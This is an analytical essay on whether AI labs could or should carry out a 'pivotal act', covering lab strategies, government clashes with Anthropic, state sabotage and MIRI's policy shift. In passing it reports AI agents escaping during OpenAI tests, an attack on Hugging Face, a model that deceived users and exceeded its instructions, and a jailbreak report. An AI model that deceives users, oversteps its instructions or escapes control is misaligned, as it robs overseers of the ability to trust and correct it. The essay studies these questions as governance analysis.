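Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They announced that the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing until it had built one. Investors put in $1 billion within three months.

No other lab has announced a plan so similar to the first part of a pivotal act. The founders wanted to advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they hoped that having no products would protect them from commercial pressure. If such a company succeeded, it would go from having no products to having a system stronger than anyone else's, and rivals and governments would have seen no earlier releases that could warn them.

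In their announcement, however, the founders did not explain what they would do with a superintelligence once they had one, or how they would deal with a careless developer a year behind them. They may have expected to sell it, share it or hand it to a government. The actor would be a company at least until the system was finished, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the company planned to act against anyone.

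The company has also struggled to maintain the conditions such a plan needs. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta, a competitor, in the summer of 2025, taking whatever he knew of its research. In an interview that November, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do and prepare. He didn't rule out going straight to superintelligence, but his reasons for doubting that approach are similar to the case for gradual strengthening.

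### Amodei's denial

Many people suspect Anthropic of a simpler strategy. According to Jacob Coxon, its staff kept racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible. In November 2026, Amodei denied that this was the company's plan. He wrote that his Race to the Top "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" and described it as a way to get other companies to copy good practices.

He conceded a "real tension" in being ahead, because the leading company can pull the others up with more force but also speeds up the whole field. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

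Amodei denies roughly the first half of a pivotal act and proposes nothing like the second. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead is consistent with that denial, for as long as the lead lasts. He expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. This would be a gradual strengthening of defenses, though a system able to defend the world's computers against hostile AI could probably attack them too.

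But he still wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, so he rejects a race between companies while accepting one between countries. The two races are hard to separate in practice because private companies build America's AI. If the United States has to stay ahead of China, some American lab has to keep advancing the frontier, and Anthropic is one of very few that can.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

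None of these documents describes a company using its AI to shut down its rivals. Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a lab would do harm just by planning to do this. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he reported hearing dozens of people in AI safety circles argue for such a plan, at least a dozen of them seriously.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A lab that intends to shut down its rivals has to hold that intention for years while it builds the AI, and has to hire people willing to carry it out.
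2. The intention gets out, because staff change jobs and talk.
3. Rivals learn that if they come second, the winner may break into their systems or destroy their hardware. They fear for their property and even their physical safety, since such an attack could go wrong.
4. Finishing first now matters much more to them. They take bigger risks, spend less on safety, and may start planning a pivotal act of their own.
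5. Other institutions stop trusting the lab, so it loses the cooperation it would need for any peaceful solution.
6. The plan has then made disaster more likely before anyone has carried it out, and may have ruined its own chances.

He added in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that such plans affect relations between labs and militaries. A lab that seems ready to change the whole world at once keeps causing alarm in a way that many institutions working piece by piece do not.

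Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for use against an escaped AI or a country that is developing AGI recklessly. But he objects to AGI labs building them.

Advocates of a pivotal act usually reply that the alternatives are worse. One reader of Critch's essay thought most of them would admit that a pivotal act will probably fail, but would still choose it because they think regulation is even less likely to work. Someone who expects every other plan to fail can accept most of Critch's six steps and still want a lab to prepare for a pivotal act.

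Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let *r* be the chance that cooperation succeeds if no lab plans a pivotal act. Let *d* be the amount by which a known plan reduces that chance, and *p* the chance that the act works if cooperation fails. Planning improves the overall odds only if

*p* × (1 − *r* + *d*) > *d*.

For a pessimist who puts *r* at 5%, *d* at 3% and *p* at 5%, planning the act raises the chance of success from 5% to about 7%, of which 2% comes from cooperation and 4.9% from the act. An optimist who uses the same *p* but puts *r* at 50% and *d* at 20% finds that the plan lowers the chance from 50% to 33.5%. Both think the act would almost certainly fail, but they disagree about how much planning it would reduce the chance of success through cooperation.

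These numbers are invented, but they show why the labs' record matters to both sides. Every real step towards cooperation raises *r* and makes a pivotal act harder to defend. The labs' reciprocal openness in the autumn of 2026 raised *r* a little. The pessimist could answer that no lab had slowed down in response to a rival slowing down. The pessimist could also hope to avoid Critch's objection by keeping the plan secret.

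### Why silence is weak evidence

A lab that intended a pivotal act would have strong reasons not to announce it, because doing so would alarm its rivals, drive away customers and staff, and perhaps lead to prosecution. A lab with no such plan also has little reason to discuss one. Outsiders should therefore expect silence in both cases.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has a plan for decisive advantage, and that a lab with a plan would stay silent 95% of the time and a lab without one 99% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only from 10% to about 9.6%. A denial is little more informative, because a lab with a secret plan would also deny having one if asked.

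Other evidence is stronger. Lawyers in Musk's case read years of OpenAI's private messages and questioned its leaders under oath. The material made public showed quarrels, ambition and fear of a dictatorship, but apparently no plan to disable competitors. None of the prominent researchers who quit in 2026 and accused their former employers of recklessness seems to have alleged such a plan. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let evaluators work inside the companies, which would make secret preparations harder.

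This evidence makes a detailed, long-standing plan at either company unlikely, but it offers much less reassurance about what a lab might decide later. If a lab's leaders had a decisive system and a reckless rival close behind, they could decide to use it within a week, and no earlier emails would show that intention.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

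The best account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

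If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the military and its partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin found these threats inconsistent, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

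Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the changeover. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

The two restrictions existed only in a contract. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He partly based this on an Anthropic executive having questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's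 president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and struck down a designation made under one law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

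Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. Judge Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. According to a passage quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design a future Claude to refuse some military work. The majority didn't accuse Anthropic of bad motives, and thought the law didn't require them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, not contractors who are open about their terms.

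On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018.

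Henderson seems to have the stronger argument about this particular law, because on the majority's reading almost any AI company is a potential risk. But the Pentagon's case reflects a real problem, since a government that uses a private company's AI in war has reason to worry about who trains it. The only outside brief on the government's side came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump. According to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the brief argued that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm.

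The Pentagon reacted this strongly to two contractual limits and a question from one executive. A lab preparing to disable other companies' computers would give any government far more cause for alarm, which makes a pivotal act less feasible.

The government wanted Anthropic's technology as much as it wanted to punish the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Claude Mythos. A lab with a decisive system should therefore expect its government to try to take control of the system. If the government succeeded, it would decide whether to carry out a pivotal act and for what purpose.

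The dispute is weaker evidence that a state could stop a lab. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and one of its two designations failed in court. Anthropic says the dispute cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still held the largest public offering on record. Procurement law would also do little to stop a company with an overwhelmingly powerful AI.

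Rival labs did not act together either. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". If the leading labs had jointly refused, Hegseth would have had no comparable vendor. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities.

Anthropic wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position (Anthropic), and it kept its word despite considerable harm to itself. A pivotal act would need leaders with that kind of resolve, but Anthropic's leaders used theirs to refuse a contract and go to court. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Anthropic stated that no private company should take part in operational decisions. Its leaders would have to abandon that principle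 to carry out a pivotal act.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The second confrontation was much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody outside the company could use it.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs those days from the accounts of people on both sides. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report on how it had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat without giving details.

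At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter that used export controls to forbid any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

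Anthropic disputed the government's reason for the order. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. After reviewing a report that it believed was the basis of the order, Anthropic concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the government's standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access and fixing the problem.

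The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The models had been offline for more than two weeks.

The episode is useful evidence of how quickly a government can act, since only about a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown. A pivotal act needs time for preparation and execution (*A* in the condition set out at the beginning), and a lab could lose much of that time if someone raised the alarm. The alarm needn't be accurate. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a leading model over something trivial. The government wasn't responding to a bid for power, though, so the episode doesn't show how it would treat one.

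The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were born abroad. It barred employees who were foreign nationals from the models they worked on, so a lab couldn't avoid an order like this by keeping its best system internal.

The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Amazon did not explain its motives, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security. A lab's closest partners may be the first to report it, because they see its systems early and have their own relations with the government to protect.

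Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. A company that had decided on a pivotal act might not obey, and might even treat the first telephone call as a reason to act at once, which is the kind of haste Critch feared. Governments that can intervene within hours may therefore deter a lab that is still preparing but hurry one that is nearly ready.

An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the government, and a person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Amodei had proposed a similar law in his June essay, which would give the government the power to block dangerous models but limit it to four kinds of risk and protect it against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to how the government had used such a power.

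### Sabotage by rival states

Foreign governments have no contracts to cancel and no export licences to withhold. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that these governments would use sabotage instead. They argue that when a state sees a rival close to superintelligence, the rival may succeed and dominate it, or may lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, and that either danger is reason enough to stop the project.

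*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how a state could escalate to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. It could start by spying, then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then openly attack data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them. They argue that since each great power can do this to the others, none can expect to complete such a bid. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation of the great powers.

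The argument is about states, but it applies to a lab as well. China would have little reason to care whether an American company or the American government was about to gain decisive power over it. Amodei's entente would be an even more obvious target, because its members would be openly seeking a lasting advantage.

Sabotage remains a prediction, and no confirmed state attack on a frontier training run seems to have become public. The prediction also depends on doubtful assumptions. A rival has to notice the danger in time, but AI improves gradually and nobody knows which training run will be decisive. If AI systems begin to improve very quickly, foreign spies could also find out too late. An attack on one data centre may achieve little if the lab has others. Bombing a nuclear power's territory could start a war, so a threat to do so may not be believable.

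A lab's own government can stop it more easily than a rival state can, because it can order the company to stop and call on suppliers and partners who already know what the lab is building. A lab might avoid this by persuading its government to back the plan, but the government would then expect to control the system, and rival states would have even more reason to attack it.

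## How the two sides read the record, and how much it can show

Before most of the events since 2022, both sides of the argument about pivotal acts already expected labs to behave badly. One side fears gradual measures will fail and wants something decisive, while the other thinks many partial improvements could be enough even if labs are careless. Each can cite dropped promises and rushed tests as support.

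### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of plan

In MIRI's 2017 plan, an adequate project would use a limited AGI to end the period of acute risk. Yudkowsky still had that target in June 2022, when he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would settle for an AGI that completed a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. He thought the field was nowhere near achieving even this.

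Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the research push the institute had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI changed its main aim to persuading the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI by international agreement.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in January 2024 in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He wrote that the difficulties of such an agreement were so obvious that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a solution that used aligned AI. He said MIRI switched because it had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to.

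Neither reason is a complaint about how labs behave, though the update does mention the labs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made them think there was less time. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had also signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Bourgon counted this among the hopeful signs.

The dates also make lab conduct an unlikely cause of MIRI's change of course, which came in 2023, before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and more than two years before Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The technical forecast was decisive for at least one defender of MIRI's position, who wrote in a comment under the update that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought somebody would solve alignment in time.

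MIRI has kept its new aim. In May 2024, MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* set the goal of getting major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. As a smaller first step, MIRI asked governments and labs to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to. MIRI's governance researchers have since drafted a treaty, described by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Bourgon was still discussing such an agreement in May 2026, on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*

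Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI also considered whether a state could do what MIRI's researchers had once hoped a lab would do. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four futures. In one, the US government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of its development everywhere, which is close to a pivotal act by a state. They find the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in that future, in a lightly regulated world like today's, and in one where countries hold each other back by sabotage. They accept only the fourth, an off-switch followed by a halt.

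A worldwide halt would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act, since it would stop later developers from building an unsafe system. Critch would call it a pivotal process, because many governments would bring it about. MIRI has therefore given up on a lab and its AI as the means of ending the danger, but it still wants a decisive end to it.

### Where the labs' conduct enters MIRI's argument

Lab conduct became more prominent in MIRI's writing in 2025. *The Problem* gives three reasons to expect a superintelligence to have the wrong goals, and one is that labs and researchers aren't approaching alignment "in an effective and serious way". Its evidence includes lax information security, poor strategic planning and the end of Superalignment. It concludes that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few experts can recognise a fatal flaw in a proposal and too many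 people have reasons to oversell their own. If that is right, nobody could assemble the adequate project that the 2017 plan needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concluded from public reports and private dealings that the top executives "don't seem like the kind of rule-abiding or honest people" one can feasibly make deals with. They advise governments to distrust any plan that needs Altman's agreement. They make a partial exception for Demis Hassabis, who in their experience kept his word, but call this a low-confidence recommendation.

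This is the clearest case of lab conduct shaping the advice of people who once hoped for a pivotal act. But their judgement of the executives mainly affects who they think should have a say in a halt, and they would want one even if the executives were honest. They write in the same piece that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if OpenAI did close, another developer would carry on. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reports that they want even Safe Superintelligence, the lab Sutskever founded to put safety first, to shut down.

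*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a forum essay, comes closest to making the labs' record the whole case for changing strategy. It argues that one aligned AI protects nobody unless it stops others from building unaligned ones, that the labs apparently don't intend a pivotal act, and that people worried about extinction should therefore work on regulation. The argument is valid, but the labs' silence is weak evidence that they don't intend a pivotal act.

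Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause gave these critics their best example. Mowshowitz collected their reactions. Yudkowsky, who had never trusted the policy, asked others to update their views and "not always be surprised in the same direction". He also told them to judge his cynicism only by final outcomes, and to ignore promises that a lab hasn't yet had to keep. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capability. When that assurance lapsed, employees pointed to the RSP, but Anthropic then removed the promise to pause from that too.

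David Dalrymple, another safety researcher, favored nearly the opposite policy after the same event. He thought voluntary commitments had been a nice idea while they could still lead to a multilateral agreement. Once that hope was gone, he thought racing was the right move for safety as well as profit. So even people who agree that a promise failed, and roughly why, can disagree about what labs should do next.

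### How advocates of gradual strengthening read it

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano conceded most of the bad news in advance. He accepted that refraining from building powerful AI is a hard policy problem, of a kind countries have often failed to solve even when the stakes were clear. He had once given humanity about a 50% chance of rising to such a challenge, but he lowered that estimate because of the response to COVID. He also expected that companies could sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

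Christiano still called a pivotal act "misguided". He argued that a lab with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Anyone who prefers that route to ordinary political influence, in his view, must be extremely confident that politics will fail. He thought political success would be historically unusual, but gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. MIRI has moved towards him on this narrow point and now puts its effort into politics, though it asks for far more than most politicians would consider.

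Christiano bases his hope more on a forecast about AI than on trust in labs. He expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. That forecast is now close to being tested. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for such a doubling, and its automated search for jailbreaks is a small example of the help Christiano had in mind. But faster safety research helps only if it keeps up with the AI it is meant to make safe, and in September Anthropic's head of alignment science said the company had no plan yet for superintelligence.

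Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, makes the most direct case that bad conduct needn't be fatal. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he saw a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the fields devoted to preventing one hardly grew. He kept to this view in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. According to a summary by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds of a good outcome even if humanity stayed reckless, but insisted that this was far too much risk to accept. His optimism evidently doesn't come from the labs' record, since one part of the interview has the heading "The world is handling AGI about as badly as possible".

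He gets much of it from safety measures that require little sacrifice. If one lab finds a way to make its systems much safer with little sacrifice, competitors may adopt it without becoming more virtuous. This fits the labs' behaviour fairly well, because they mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep. It also shows the limit of the approach, since nobody knows whether easy measures will be enough for a system much more capable than its overseers.

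Karnofsky also rejected the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, an agreement would do less than its supporters hope, because some developers don't want to slow down even if everyone else does. The executives who called for pacing in September 2026 described a situation much more like a prisoner's dilemma, though none of them has yet slowed down because a rival did.

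### Ten people inside a careless lab

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, plans for a worse case. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025) he argues that safety researchers think too much about a responsible lab with a long lead. He describes several situations they might face instead:

- A lab holds itself to a demanding standard, such as a less than 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use.
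- A fairly reasonable lab is in such a rush that it can't apply safeguards carefully.
- A lab is rushed, incompetent at safety and unwilling to try hard.
- A lab or country is fighting for its existence and would as soon lose to AI as to its enemy.

Shlegeris then imagines ten worried employees at the lab that won't try hard, with perhaps 3% of its computing power and little political influence. They can gather evidence of danger, study alignment and install safeguards, as long as the safeguards need few resources and don't get in colleagues' way. Researchers elsewhere could help by designing methods for them to use. He thinks that if a careless lab were clearly ahead, more careful labs might do better to produce safety research it could adopt than to perfect their own systems.

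Commenters doubted that the ten could do much. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that almost every useful measure changes someone's workflow, and guessed that the group would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. Another reader noted that even 3% might exceed what OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withheld. A third suggested that a lab afraid of leaks might move its most advanced project into a small trusted group, which would leave the ten with nothing to monitor.

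OpenAI's record gives some support to both sides. The Superalignment team couldn't get the chips it asked for, even with a public promise and the chief scientist's backing, and Shlegeris's ten people, without such backing, would presumably do worse. But a few employees who insisted on running OpenAI's monitors during every test might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI now uses a far larger share of its computing power for monitoring than Shlegeris assumed his ten would get.

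### Whether the question is badly posed

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objects to the idea of a pivotal act itself. He argues that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. In his view, people start to look for one heroic deed and judge everything else by it. They treat an AI as either strong enough for the deed or too weak to matter, and a safety method as either effective on strong systems or useless. He compares AI safety to a nuclear power plant with layers of defence, where firefighters might save the plant in an emergency but nobody would design it to depend on them.

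Kulveit would ask which forces push developers towards safety and how to strengthen them. Profit is one such force. He expects developers to come to want parts of alignment anyway, because an aligned system works better, though he doesn't claim this will be enough. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example, because the model deceived users about its work and exceeded its instructions, which made it both a worse product and more dangerous.

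The usual answer is that some dangers have a threshold. If humanity must leave the period in which one careless developer can destroy it, helpful measures must together be enough to end that period, and people who never ask whether they are may be fooling themselves. This is a fair demand, and it applies to Kulveit's forces too. Profit gives a lab a reason to fix deception that customers notice, but much less reason to fix a fault that would appear only when the AI was able to take over.

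### Weak restraint counts against both strategies

Weak restraint by AI labs damages several plans at once, including some that its critics like, so a broken promise does not always support the side a reader already favours.

| Strategy | What it needs from labs | What weak restraint does to it |
|---|---|---|
| A pivotal act by a careful lab | One leading lab that holds back for as long as safety takes, then acts | Removes a condition the plan can't do without |
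| Gradual strengthening that relies on labs' own care | Most frontier labs accept substantial costs, repeatedly | Weakens every layer that labs are supposed to supply |
| Gradual strengthening through cheap measures and outside pressure | Labs adopt what costs them little and obey the law | Does limited damage, and makes outside pressure more important |
| An international halt | Labs comply once states enforce it | Strengthens the case for a halt, but labs may lobby against one |

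The record counts most against a careful pivotal act, because the lab must hold back alone, under extreme temptation, and can't make up for a single lapse by doing well elsewhere. It also counts against a gradual strategy built on scaling policies and voluntary testing, for much the same reason. Carlsmith supports restraint and thinks a wiser civilisation would use a great deal of it as AI became transformative. He is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international agreement, though more hopeful about regulation.

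Someone who stops expecting the labs to be careful therefore still has to choose between low-effort measures, law and a worldwide halt. The record helps somewhat with that choice, because it shows that governments have moved quickly in particular cases and slowly on general rules. It doesn't show whether alignment is easy enough for low-effort measures to work, which is what Karnofsky and MIRI mainly disagree about.

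### How far one broken promise should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the leading labs would not hold back when it mattered most, and let *E* be the event that a lab drops a public safety promise. The ratio is

P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false).

A ratio of 1 means the event is equally likely either way, so the event should change nobody's mind. To update, a reader expresses their initial opinion as odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio.

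Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the labs wouldn't hold back. They expect a 60% chance of seeing a dropped promise if the labs wouldn't hold back, and a 20% chance if they would. A dropped promise is therefore three times as likely in the first case, so seeing one moves them from even odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

Now suppose three labs drop promises. If the cases are independent, each multiplies the odds by 3, so the odds reach 27 to 1, a probability of just over 96%.

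But suppose a single cause, such as a government that stopped caring about safety, decided whether each of the three labs kept its promise. Once the first lab has dropped its promise, the other two will drop theirs too, whether or not *H* is true. Those two cases therefore add no evidence about *H*, and the right answer is still 75%.

Real cases usually fall in between. Each later case should count only for what it adds to the earlier ones. If a second dropped promise, given the first, has a 90% chance under *H* and a 75% chance otherwise, its ratio is only 1.2. With the same figures for the third, the total is

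3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.32,

which gives a probability of about 81%. Treating the cases as independent would have overstated the odds more than sixfold.

Several of the failures in the labs' record are linked, so they count for less as evidence than separate failures would. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their caution depend partly on competitors, and all for the same reason. Bloom's two disappointments with Anthropic involved one company, many of the same people and the same competitive pressure. The shortage of chips for Superalignment probably got worse because Sutskever had lost the board fight. A list of ten such failures might provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

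Evidence of restraint needs the same discount. OpenAI's first halt, its new monitoring and Amodei's call for pacing all followed from the attack on Hugging Face, so they show how labs responded to one frightening incident. A costly delay with a separate cause would count for more. If labs that would hold back when it mattered were twice as likely to delay like this as labs that wouldn't, seeing one such delay would lower the 75% in the example to 60%.

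### Evidence about labs and evidence about strategy

The calculation so far concerns what labs are like. The likelihood ratios for the dispute over strategy are much closer to 1. Suppose people who expect gradual measures to fail would have given weak restraint a 90% chance, and people who expect them to succeed would have given it 80%, since Christiano and Karnofsky never relied on virtuous labs. The ratio is then 1.125, so someone undecided between the two views should move from 50% to about 53% confidence that gradual measures will fail.

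A critic replying to MIRI's communications strategy complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before disaster. The standard defence is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Another commenter accepted this only in part, noting that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it should appear before impact. That objection seems right. To learn from the labs' record, the two sides need to say in advance where their predictions differ.

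Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the probability was near zero. That month, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay in November is the best candidate so far for such a pause, though he could reasonably say that six weeks is too short.

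In 2022, Yudkowsky predicted that if a lab saw signs that its AI might be planning to kill people, managers would continue anyway, because they couldn't be certain and rivals were close behind. OpenAI did better than this in one way in 2026, when it stopped training twice after its agents escaped, but it resumed within weeks both times. Nobody had evidence as alarming as he imagined, so the prediction remains mostly untested.

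### Which way the evidence misleads

*There are very few frontier labs.* With only about four, one unusual chief executive can change the overall outcome. If each of four labs independently has a 20% chance of being careful enough, there is a 59% chance that at least one is, but less than a 0.2% chance that all four are. Judging by the typical lab therefore understates the chance that a suitable lab exists and overstates the chance that all of them would voluntarily coordinate. However, a pivotal act needs the leading lab to be careful, and the chance that any given leader is careful is still 20%.

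*The same people keep appearing.* Altman was at the centre of the board crisis and the exit agreements. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and many of the best-known critics worked at one or both companies. This overlap makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is, so observers tend to be overconfident in whatever they conclude. But as long as these people stay in charge, their past behaviour is a better guide to the labs' future than strangers' behaviour would be.

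*Reporting favours conflict and publicity.* Journalists hear from people who quit or have complaints, and a routine decision to spend another week on tests rarely becomes news. This makes labs look less careful than they are. Labs' own announcements have the opposite bias, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from correcting them. Lobbying is less visible than public statements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York legislator on the "long history" of technology companies saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Public calls for regulation therefore probably overstate the labs' willingness to coordinate. Secret plans for unilateral action wouldn't appear in the record, so the record is biased towards showing none.

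The record of ordinary restraint probably leans towards bad news in stories about departures and rushed tests, and towards good news in cases such as the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where much of the account came from the chief executive who ordered the delay.

Observers already know what the labs did, and hindsight makes events look more predictable than they were. Yudkowsky explains in *Cognitive biases*, an older essay on judging large risks, that people who know an outcome give it a much higher prior probability than people who don't. Someone who distrusts labs will therefore tend to feel that a broken promise was almost inevitable, and overestimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a broken promise if that distrust is warranted. Someone who trusts labs can make the same mistake about a pause. Both then see the evidence as stronger support for their existing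 view than it is.

*The stakes were too low.* No lab has had to give up a decisive lead, so good conduct in small matters makes labs look more reliable than they would be under much greater temptation. Yudkowsky's essay describes a similar mistake, in which a society used to minor floods treats them as the worst that can happen. MIRI argues, in discussing how to test AI, that you can't learn whether somebody would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you're watching. The comparison also applies to executives, though less completely, because they have risked real money and reputation.

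If labs take more care when the danger is greater, their conduct at low stakes can also make them look worse than they are. On balance, the record probably still makes a pivotal act look more feasible than it is, because the sacrifice required of labs also grows with the stakes.

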